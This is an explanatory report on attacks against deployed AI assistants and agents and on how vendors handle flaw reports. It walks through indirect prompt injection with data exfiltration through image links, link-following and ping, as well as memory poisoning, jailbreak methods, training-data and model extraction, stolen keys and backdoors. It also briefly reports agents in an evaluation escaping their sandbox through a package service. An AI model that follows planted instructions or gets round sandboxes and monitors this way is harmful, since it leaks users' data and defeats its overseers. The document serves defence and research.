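# Attacks on deployed AI systems and how vendors handle reports of abuse

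## AI features, their attackers, and how software faults are reported

An AI feature is a product function that runs on an AI model and is open to users, such as a chat assistant, an email helper, an image generator or an agent that browses the web for someone. People do harm through these features in two main ways. An adversarial attack is input or access designed to make the system break a protection it should keep. Misuse is using the feature for a harmful or forbidden purpose, whether or not any protection breaks. The two overlap, but the companies that run AI features (the vendors) often handle them through separate channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where a report belongs, and that developers often keep two or three email addresses for different kinds of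 report.

### What reaches the model

Chat and email assistants run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant what the finance team sent this week and whether any of it needs a reply. The model has no copy of the mailbox, so other software has to find the messages and add them to the model's input.

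Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot takes the user's prompt from the app, searches for relevant content and adds it to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the result to the model. After the model responds, Copilot may look up more material, runs security and privacy checks, and returns the reply to the app. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and anything the user attaches as possible sources for grounding. Copilot can open only what the user could already open, so an employee can't use it to read the boss's files. This rule protects much less against an outsider who gains influence over the assistant, because the outsider can then use the employee's access, which may be broad.

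The model's input can contain text from four sources. The developer writes the system prompt in advance, with instructions that describe the job and set limits. The user writes a request. Retrieval adds documents, in this case the finance team's emails. If the model can call tools, such as a calendar lookup or a function that sends mail, the results of those calls are added too. To call a tool, the model writes the name of a function and the values to give it. Ordinary software runs the function, and the model then runs again on everything so far plus the result.

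OpenAI (2025) has published the exact message format for its gpt-oss models. Every message has a label for one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. In one example, the input starts with a system message that contains the date and some settings. Next comes a developer message that contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and descriptions of three functions, followed by a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The model reasons briefly and calls a weather function. For the next run, the software sends the whole sequence again, with the model's reasoning, its function call and the result (sunny, 20 degrees) added at the end. The role labels are also tokens, in the same sequence as the text they mark.

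OpenAI ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system messages at the top and tool results at the bottom, but the model applies that ranking only as well as it has learned to. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured models' internal activity and found that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from its role label.

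So a sentence in a stranger's email and a request from the mailbox's owner reach the model as the same kind of input. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* therefore advises users not to tell an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. Such broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to steer the agent.

### Telling an attack from misuse

Three questions sort most problems: who supplied the input, who comes to harm, and which protection the input broke.

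Standard terms distinguish prompt injections by who supplied the input. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, and their own text overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting text in an email, page or file that the model treats as an instruction. Microsoft calls the first kind of input "malicious prompts" and the second "poisoned content".

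How seriously a vendor takes a report depends partly on the harm involved. Under Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, a manipulated answer that only the attacker sees is outside the scope of security reports, but one that reaches other users, or is used to make a decision about them, is rated more severe.

Some protections control access, such as who may read a file or send mail from an account. Others restrict what the model will produce, by training it to refuse or by placing filters around it. NIST treats deliberate circumvention of these output restrictions as a separate attacker goal, which it calls "misuse enablement".

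| Example | Who supplied the input? | Who comes to harm? | Which protection did it break? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes an assistant send out private files | An outsider | The user and the user's employer | The limit on who may see the files | Attack |
| A user tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions | The user | People outside the conversation | The safeguard against such answers | Attack and misuse |
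| A user gets scam letters with an ordinary request | The user | The people who receive the letters | None | Misuse |
| A chatbot insults someone unprompted | The user, innocently | The user | None | Neither |

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a well-known real case of the planted email. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. The attack was zero-click, meaning that the victim did not have to do anything. Security people call this kind of data theft exfiltration. It counts as an attack and not as misuse because the assistant's only user was using it properly.

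A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block, such as giving forbidden instructions. It is both an attack, because a safeguard failed, and misuse, because of what the user wanted. The harm is easy to overlook because the answer appears only on the attacker's own screen. If the answer explains how to build a weapon, the people at risk are not the vendor's customers, so a severity rule based on harm to other users fits the case badly. A researcher may break the same safeguard only to report it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Under those policies, the researcher has also misused the feature.

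Some chatbots will write scam letters without being tricked. In a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), reporters tested whether half a dozen major chatbots would write phishing emails (fraudulent messages that try to obtain money or personal details) aimed at older people. They also used the chatbots to plan a simulated campaign, including the best time of day to send the messages. If a chatbot complies without being tricked, nobody has broken into anything and the vendor has no security hole to close. The same letter is the product of a jailbreak if the chatbot first refuses and the user then persuades it with a cover story. Whether a jailbreak has occurred therefore depends on the vendor's safeguards as well as the user's actions, since there must be a safeguard against scam letters for the user to bypass.

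The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a user of Yuanbao, a chatbot made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, asked for help with some code. The chatbot replied "Get lost" and called the request dumb. The user said this happened twice within two hours, and that the requests contained nothing prohibited or sensitive. Tencent apologised, found no sign in its logs that a person had written the replies, and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Nobody had attacked or misused the chatbot. Reports like this one are content issues, in which a model produces harmful, false or offensive material but no security boundary is crossed.

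### How people report ordinary software flaws

Long before language models, software security had a routine for handling reports of flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately. The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that the report reaches someone who can help fix the problem. Staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, judging how severe it is and passing it to the responsible team. After engineers write and release a fix, the details are published, usually with credit to the finder.

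Many flaws also receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the British trade body techUK (2025), a validated flaw is ranked by the damage it could do, and security teams elsewhere use the ranking to decide what to patch first. If a flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator can take over. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that since 1988 it has accepted reports, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors, arranged periods when no one would disclose the flaw, and published advisories once the fixes were out.

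Researchers and vendors long disputed how long a reported flaw should stay secret. Immediate publication gives attackers a method before any defence exists, while open-ended silence lets a vendor put off the repair. A common compromise is 90 days. Willis (2025) describes the version used by Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team. The vendor has 90 days to fix the bug, and if it does so in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the update. Since July 2025, the team has also announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report, while withholding the technical details. The list on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page includes a report that Apple received on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

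A vendor's disclosure programme is its published channel and rules for reports. A programme that pays for reports is a bug bounty. The security company Sophos has run a public one since December 2017, and its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports 7,091 submissions, of which 1,343 earned a total of $599,695. Fewer than one in five submissions earned a payment, so there were many unpaid reports to triage, and the average payment was modest, at about $450. Sophos also stresses safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to pursue researchers who test within its rules.

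### Where AI strains the routine

Triage normally begins with trying to reproduce the fault. However, a language model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Suppose an attack works on 2% of tries and each try is independent. A triager who tests it five times will see no successes about 90% of the time and may close the report as invalid. An attacker who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.64. For the same reason, a few clean tests after a change to the model are weak evidence that the fix worked, so the vendor has to measure the attack's success rate.

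Triage staff also need to know which system they are testing. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a single model name covers several versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. On most reporting forms, the model name is the only field that identifies the system.

Flaws in language models can also be harder to repair than ordinary software faults. David C compares them with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text to the database separately, so the text can never run. A language model has no equivalent way to separate commands from other text, and David C thinks there may never be one. An older policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains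 that a model's flaws are harder to pin down than those in ordinary code because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes its behaviour. A vendor can retrain the model, reword the system prompt or add a filter. Microsoft (2025) calls such defences probabilistic because they lower the chance of an attack but may not stop every one.

After Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao produced insults in January, the company promised an internal investigation and improvements to prevent a repeat. In February, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026), a man in Xi'an asked the chatbot for a festive New Year image and, after several rounds of changes, got one with an obscene insult in place of the greeting. Tencent attributed this to abnormal outputs over a long exchange. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the two failures had the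 same cause.

The software around the model is easier to repair than the model itself. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that data could leak through images in an assistant's replies, Microsoft blocked that route outright and then closed similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. These changes left attackers fewer ways to extract data, although the model may have remained just as easy to mislead.

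People in the field disagree about how much of the process for reporting software flaws can be applied to AI. techUK's contributor argues that the CVE process will not work for AI because it suits static lines of code. The NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute are more hopeful. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their view that bounties for getting past AI safeguards could help as vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software. Both positions are tenable, because a catalogue of faulty versions more or less requires a flaw to sit in one line of code, while a private reporting channel and a deadline do not.

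Deciding what counts as fixed is harder than setting the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's position that repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and they contest it because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a 90-day deadline is reasonable for a known class. The vendor still would not know whether the next class will fail, and for a jailbreak that works once in fifty tries, somebody has to decide what success rate is low enough to close the report.

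## How the common attacks work

Every attack on an AI feature starts from something the attacker can control. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists four things that someone attacking generative AI may control: the prompts sent to the model, the documents or web pages it will read, part of its training data, and its parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. The four kinds of goal are to make the system unavailable, make it perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, obtain private information, and get outputs that the vendor forbids.

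The other standard reference is a pair of top-ten lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. One covers applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) revised it in August using data on thousands of real incidents. The other, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers agents and came out last December.

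### Indirect prompt injection

In the earlier example, an office worker asks an email assistant what the finance team sent this week. An outside attacker has already emailed the worker about an overdue invoice, and controls only that message. Part of it asks the assistant to gather certain details from the mailbox. The attacker can hide this part in tiny or white text, encode it, or include only a pointer to a web page with the rest.

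The attack takes effect only when a worker asks the model a question about invoices. The retrieval software then searches the worker's mailbox, picks out an outsider's message because it mentions invoices, and adds it to the model's input. The model treats a passage hidden in the message as part of its task and looks up the details the passage requests. It uses the worker's own access, so no permission check fails.

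The attacker still has to get the data out. If the assistant can send mail, the model can email the data to the attacker. Otherwise, the model can write a web link with the stolen details in the address, and the attacker receives them when the worker clicks it. An image works better for the attacker because it needs no click. To show an image from the web, an app must request it from the server that hosts it, and the request contains the image's full address. If the model has put a client's account number in that address, the number is in the attacker's server log as soon as the reply appears on screen.

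*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together make this theft possible, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The theft requires all three because the attacker reaches the model through the untrusted content and gets the private data out through the outside channel. Each is an ordinary product function. An email tool that can both read and send messages provides all three, and users can also create the combination by connecting tools from different companies.

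Injection can do damage beyond the theft that the trifecta describes. Planted text can make the model falsify a summary, recommend a fraudulent product, stop using its search tool, or start a task that never ends. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a worm, in which an email instructs the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list. Meta's "rule of two" would let an agent have no more than two of Willison's three properties in a session unless a human approves. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel considers such rules helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

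Vendors can make injection less likely by marking outside text as data, training the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a document, or running a detector over incoming text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and role labels as useful practices that don't create a hard boundary. Detectors that look for known phrases can miss attacks because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison considers a detector that catches 95% of attacks a failure, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

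Closing the outward route has worked better, and most vendors' repairs have taken this form. But an outward route can be hard to recognise. Willison describes a vulnerability, since fixed, in a tool that let Anthropic's Claude open links on pages it had already visited. A researcher's website offered one link per letter, and Claude spelled out its user's name by following them. The researcher had written every address in advance, so a filter looking for private data inside addresses would have found none, because the order of the visits carried the information. A ten-letter name would take only ten page requests.

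### Poisoned memory

Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. If text planted in an email or web page causes the model to save an attacker's instruction as a note, the instruction remains even after the user deletes the email. The assistant then adds it to later conversations as part of its notes about the user, with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

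*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, analyses a case in ChatGPT's Mac app. An attacker used an untrusted document or website to write instructions into the app's memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server through invisible images. The paper attributes this partly to the app trusting memory as a record of the user's own preferences, even though third-party text could change it.

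The vendor can ask the user to confirm each note the assistant saves, or record where each note came from. Confirmation works only if the user recognises a bad note, and an instruction can look like a harmless preference. Never saving anything from outside documents would be safer, but then the assistant couldn't remember the flight time in an airline's email when the user asked.

Attackers can get a similar effect by planting a document in a shared collection, such as a company's help pages. In research that Vassilev and colleagues review, a single crafted document was enough to steer a model's answers. A document planted once can affect everyone whose questions retrieve it.

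### Jailbreaks

The person attempting a jailbreak is the user, who usually controls only the prompts. Vassilev and colleagues give two general reasons why prompts alone can be enough.

Jailbreaks work partly because training gives a model competing goals. The model learns to follow instructions, keep to a requested style and play a role convincingly, but it also learns to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak sets up a situation in which refusing would conflict with the other goals, for example by asking the model to play a character who never refuses. Models also generate each token based on the tokens before it, so once a reply has begun in an agreeable tone, a refusal becomes less likely.

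The other reason is that safety training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of training. A large model is trained on text in rare languages, codes and odd spellings, and can often interpret it. The examples that teach it to refuse requests are much less varied. The model can therefore interpret a forbidden request in an unusual form even though the request is unlike anything it learned to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

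Safety classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs, can have the same gap. The main model may understand a disguised request that the classifier can't read. A classifier that checks one message at a time also misses harm spread over several. In the Crescendo attack, a user starts with harmless questions and builds on each answer until the conversation reaches forbidden material. Checking the output as well as the input helps, because the harmful content must appear there in some form. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors are also open to attack and may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. A vendor can lower the threshold for blocking, but the system will then turn away more chemistry students and nurses with legitimate questions.

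Attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. With a downloadable model, they can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the chance that the reply begins with agreement, and have a program search for a string of characters that raises that chance. Some of these strings also work on closed models that the attacker can reach only through a website. Another method, which needs no access to the target's parameters, uses one model to write prompts and another to score the target's answers so that the first can improve its attempts. More directly, an attacker can retrain a downloadable model on a small set of examples until it stops refusing. Classifiers on the vendor's servers can't monitor the retrained model because it runs elsewhere.

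Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection because developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection. A developer may reasonably think that a chatbot's embarrassing answer is the model vendor's problem, but has to deal with the problem if a stranger can use an email to steal customer data through the developer's product. An attacker can also combine the two techniques by planting text that contains a jailbreak to get past the model's training.

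### Extracting training data and other users' inputs

A language model learns by predicting text, and sometimes the best way to predict a passage is to memorise it. An attacker can give the model the opening words of a memorised passage and let it continue. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others planted invented strings, called canaries, in training data and measured how strongly the model had memorised them. Later researchers recovered parts of *New York Times* articles by starting from one sentence and feeding each continuation back to the model.

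The more an attacker already knows, the more they can extract from the model, and larger models are more likely to reproduce training data exactly. The results aren't always reliable. A model may attach a real email address to the wrong person, so the attacker has to check each result against another source.

Membership inference aims only to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, so an attacker can score a candidate record and compare the result with scores for similar text that the model has probably never seen. If the model was trained on one hospital's files, a positive result shows that someone was a patient there. Microsoft distinguishes this from attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a record and deduces the rest, and from property inference, which reveals facts about the whole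 dataset, such as the proportion of records in a sensitive group.

The value of a membership test depends on what share of the candidate records are members, meaning they were in the training data. Suppose a test flags 90% of members and wrongly flags 10% of nonmembers. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are members, the test flags 9 members and 99 nonmembers. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, so the attacker has learned little about any one person. If half the candidates are members, 90% of the flags are correct.

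Removing a record after training is difficult. The thorough method is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. Researchers have extracted supposedly deleted material from models that went through cheaper procedures. Vendors can remove personal details from the data before training, but only those their filters detect.

Other private text, such as the system prompt and retrieved documents, never enters the parameters, but a user may get the model to repeat it just by asking. One defence compares each reply with the hidden text and blocks close matches. This catches exact copies but can miss translations and paraphrases, which share few words with the original. It is safer to keep anything the user isn't allowed to see out of the input, especially other users' messages. One user's messages can reach another's conversation only if the vendor's software mixes up stored data, or if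 the vendor trains a model on the messages and the model memorises them.

### Model extraction

A company may spend heavily on a model and then let anyone query it. An attacker can use the model's answers to work out some of its parameters or to train a different model that behaves like the original.

Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and others recovered one layer of several commercial language models, along with a previously unpublished measure of the models' internal size. At its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the internal list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each answer comes with a list of 100,000 scores, but these lists can vary in only 4,000 independent directions, whatever the prompts. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 4,000 lists can count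 the independent directions to learn the internal size.

The directions also reveal the final matrix, up to a change of coordinates. If *W* is the matrix and *h* the internal list, the scores are *Wh*. For any invertible matrix *A*, *Wh* equals (*WA*)(*A*⁻¹*h*), so an attacker can't tell *W* from *WA* using the scores alone. The attack doesn't reveal the earlier layers. It requires the scores, which some vendors' programming interfaces return directly or let users infer by adjusting the odds of particular tokens. Vendors can restrict both functions, but legitimate developers use them too.

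Training a copy on a model's outputs takes less mathematics and can yield more. The attacker sends a large and varied set of prompts, saves the replies, and trains another model to reproduce them. The copy has different parameters and may have a different design, but Microsoft still counts a functionally equivalent copy as model theft. Query limits slow this down, but an attacker can spread the work over many accounts, and each request on its own may look like normal use. Copying that stays within every technical limit and only breaks the vendor's terms is misuse, not an attack in the sense used here.

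### Altered inputs

Image and text classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as "permitted" and "forbidden". An attacker who controls an input can change it slightly so that the classifier puts it in a different category, while people still see the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the opposite lane.

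A simple classifier shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image by whether the total is above zero. A modest colour image has about 150,000 pixel values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, although no single pixel has changed noticeably. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker who has the parameters can calculate the most damaging direction similarly. An attacker without the parameters can probe the classifier with repeated queries, or design the change on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

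Attackers can alter text with synonyms, misspellings or look-alike characters. These changes matter for AI features because content filters and safety classifiers are often the kind of model that attackers target this way. Models that accept both text and images give attackers more inputs to manipulate. An image can also contain instructions, so attackers can use it for prompt injection.

The usual defence is to generate altered examples and include them in training. This makes the classifier more resistant to similar changes, but it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it takes more resources with each added combination of text, image and sound. Vendors could instead try to detect and reject altered inputs, but Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting them is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a detector doesn't avoid the original problem.

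### Stolen accounts and exhausted resources

Some attacks use stolen credentials and need no weakness in the model. An API key is a secret string that tells a vendor which customer is making a request. Anyone who obtains it can use the model at that customer's expense, and any misuse will appear under the customer's account in the vendor's records. A stolen login may also expose saved conversations and connected files.

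Keys leak in familiar ways, such as phishing or published code, and agents create another. If a coding agent can read the file where a developer keeps passwords, planted instructions can direct it to send them to an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list this problem as identity and privilege abuse, in which leaked credentials let agents act far beyond their intended scope. Attackers can also supply their own key. Willison describes a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Cowork that allowed this. The agent could contact only approved web addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service. Planted instructions containing the attacker's key made the agent upload the victim's files to the attacker's account on that service.

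Short-lived keys and spending limits reduce the damage from a stolen key, but they don't help the vendor recognise the theft, since any request with a valid key looks like it came from the key's owner.

In an exhaustion attack, the attacker sends many requests, or a few that require long answers, until other users face delays or the owner faces a large bill. Agents make this worse because each step normally sends the whole history back to the model. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a loop of 100 steps makes the model process about 5 million tokens (1,000 × 100 × 101 / 2), unless the software reuses earlier work. An attacker can start such a loop by planting a document for someone else's agent to read, and that person pays for the processing. OWASP advises capping the number of requests from each source, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite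 Limited Incidents*. The cap has to be high enough for legitimate heavy users, and an attacker can exceed it by using many accounts.

### Where NIST and OWASP differ

The NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists cover most of the same ground but divide it differently.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | NIST term | OWASP term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Text the feature reads | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection; for agents, agent goal hijack |
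| Poisoned memory | Text the feature saves | No class of its own | Prompt injection; for agents, memory and context poisoning |
| Jailbreak | The user's own prompts | Direct prompting attack | Prompt injection |
| Extraction of training data or inputs | Prompts | Privacy compromise | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Model extraction | Prompts in bulk | Privacy compromise | Unbounded consumption |
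| Altered inputs | An image or text | Evasion | No class of its own |
| Stolen accounts and keys | A valid login or key | No class of its own | For agents, identity and privilege abuse |
| Exhaustion of resources | Requests, or text the feature reads | Availability breakdown | Unbounded consumption |

The term "prompt injection" causes the most confusion. OWASP applies it to any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, even when a legitimate user typed it. Willison's narrower definition excludes jailbreaks. Invicti (2026), a security company, notes that the new OWASP edition widened the term to include instructions that persist in memory and attacks through images or sound. Two counts of "prompt injections" may therefore measure different things.

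OWASP also lists risks that need no attacker. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists misinformation among the ten and places excessive agency third. An assistant has excessive agency if it has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, so a mistake or manipulation does more harm than it should. NIST leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its taxonomy.

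Both sources include attacks made before a feature is in use. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training set, for example by buying an expired web domain that the developer still collects data from. The material can create a backdoor, so that a particular phrase makes the finished model drop its safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that backdoors can survive later safety training.

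OWASP ranks prompt injection first based on the judgement of practitioners. It would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the counts would look the same if attackers seldom tried injection.

### Can injection be fixed while instructions and data share a channel?

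Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the telephone network as an example of a technology that had this problem and solved it. Phone switches once took commands as tones on the same line as the conversation, so a caller could control them by whistling. The phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel.

Language models have no separate channel for commands. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that this rules out a complete fix inside the model. They start from the fact that a model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, using the same rule no matter who wrote it. They then define a security requirement called semantic-faithful control. Under this requirement, decisions such as whether to refuse, call a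 tool or save a memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how it is encoded, so two inputs with the same meaning must lead to the same decision.

Their argument has three parts. In the first, an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two sources are equally common, even the best possible observer has an error rate of

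½ × (1 − *TV*),

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a *TV* of 0.99 the error rate is 0.5%. Any overlap leaves some error.

The second part is that attention, the operation that combines information from different places in the input, adds together contributions from trusted and untrusted text. The internal state that determines whether the model calls a tool therefore contains some of both. The third part is that training uses a finite number of examples, but the same message can be encoded in unlimited ways, so training can't guarantee correct behaviour on all of them.

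The result is narrower than the word "impossible" suggests. Overlap is easy to show for single tokens, since "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in a stranger's email. But a model's later layers also take account of position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that overlap exists there too. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge a passage's source largely by how it sounds, which makes the assumption realistic for current models, but a future model might separate trusted from untrusted text much better. The proof also rules out only a guarantee, not a very low failure rate. However, the error formula is an average over typical text, whereas attackers search for the cases that fail.

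Separating the channels would still leave problems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a useful agent must sometimes follow instructions it finds in data. For example, a programmer may want it to read a manual and follow the steps. Even if every word were perfectly labeled, something would have to decide which outside instructions the agent should follow. Data can also mislead an agent without containing instructions. A forged invoice with the wrong account number can lead the agent to pay a thief, even if it treats the whole invoice only as information.

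### Limiting the damage by design

The proof doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow, and much current work on defences focuses on such systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. The model can request an action, but a reference monitor, which is ordinary software that enforces a written policy, must approve it first. The monitor's decisions don't depend on whether planted text has fooled the model.

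For the worker's question about the finance team, the policy could let the assistant read mail and show text, but not send messages, follow links or load outside images. The planted email might still spoil the summary, but it could not get the account number out, because the monitor would block every available route. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. David C relays a simple version, in which a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges. A stranger can't send mail from the worker's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email can't either.

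Applied strictly, that rule would stop an assistant from answering the stranger's email. Designers can recover some usefulness by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted emails but has no tools, and ordinary code passes its results to the next step. In a system called CaMeL, an interpreter runs the first model's plan and checks each step against the policy.

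When a task requires moving private data, the software can label each piece with where it came from and where it may go. Labels work well in ordinary programs, which handle variables separately. A language model mixes everything in its input, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries every label the input had. After the assistant has read a salary file and a stranger's email, its reply counts as both confidential and untrustworthy, even if it only says that a meeting starts at three. Before long every output has every label, and the system must either block nearly everything or make exceptions. People who have to approve the exceptions get tired of checking them, and in an Anthropic experiment that Willison describes, most people approved a plainly dangerous command.

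Writing the policy is also difficult. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task changes with each request and its user describes it in everyday language. A second language model could translate the request into a policy, but the policy would be only as reliable as that model. Policies can also control the wrong thing. Anthropic's coding agent once required approval for many commands that send data out, but not for *ping*, a basic network test. Planted instructions could get the agent to leak secrets by putting them in the name of the server it pinged. Fogel has seen lists of approved commands make attacks easier because they already included everything the attacker needed.

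OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits the outbound requests that could transfer private data, using fixed rules that planted text can't override. OpenAI says injections can still affect the accuracy of answers, and that the mode is meant for people at elevated risk because it removes some functions. Willison welcomed the mode, and inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

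Anthropic relies more on models. In the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, an AI system judges whether each action is safe, and a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026 recorded no successful injections. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such judge could catch a malicious software package if a project's setup notes present it as a routine installation. The two approaches can be combined, and a good judge in front of a strict policy would leave fewer attacks for the policy to block. Only the policy guarantees that an attacker can't succeed by finding better wording, and only for the actions it covers.

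Some critics think that capable agents will eventually escape any such enclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation escaped one by using a shared service for downloading software packages to reach the internet and communicate with one another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to an incomplete enclosure, since the package service could make outside requests for the agents and nothing checked those requests. That diagnosis is fair, but it also shows that the guarantee is hard to achieve, because the monitor must cover every route, including those through services installed for another purpose.

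Restricting a chatbot's actions does little against a jailbreak, because the harm is in the answer itself and the chatbot is there to answer questions. A monitor can stop a chatbot from sending email, but it can't distinguish a dangerous explanation from a harmless one without interpreting the text. That requires a classifier, which can miss harmful content. Vendors can still log conversations, close the accounts of people who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks, and verify the identity of those who want access to riskier capabilities.

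## What experiments and attack competitions have measured

Most tests of AI features produce a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieved their goal. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In a month-long public competition in 2025, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts made an AI agent break its rules, a rate of 3.4%. The organisers reported an average of 12.7%, because they divided by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. They also reported 100%, because every model eventually showed every forbidden behaviour on their list.

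### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes that competition, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models from eight companies. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and competitors did not know which model they were attacking. In one scenario, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun anyway. An AI judge scored the attempts, and experts from the UK and US government AI institutes ruled on appeals.

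Competitors could type their attacks into the chat or plant them in data that the agent would read. Planted attacks (indirect injection) succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and typed ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Competitors chose their own targets and methods, so part of the gap may come from where the strongest competitors spent their time.

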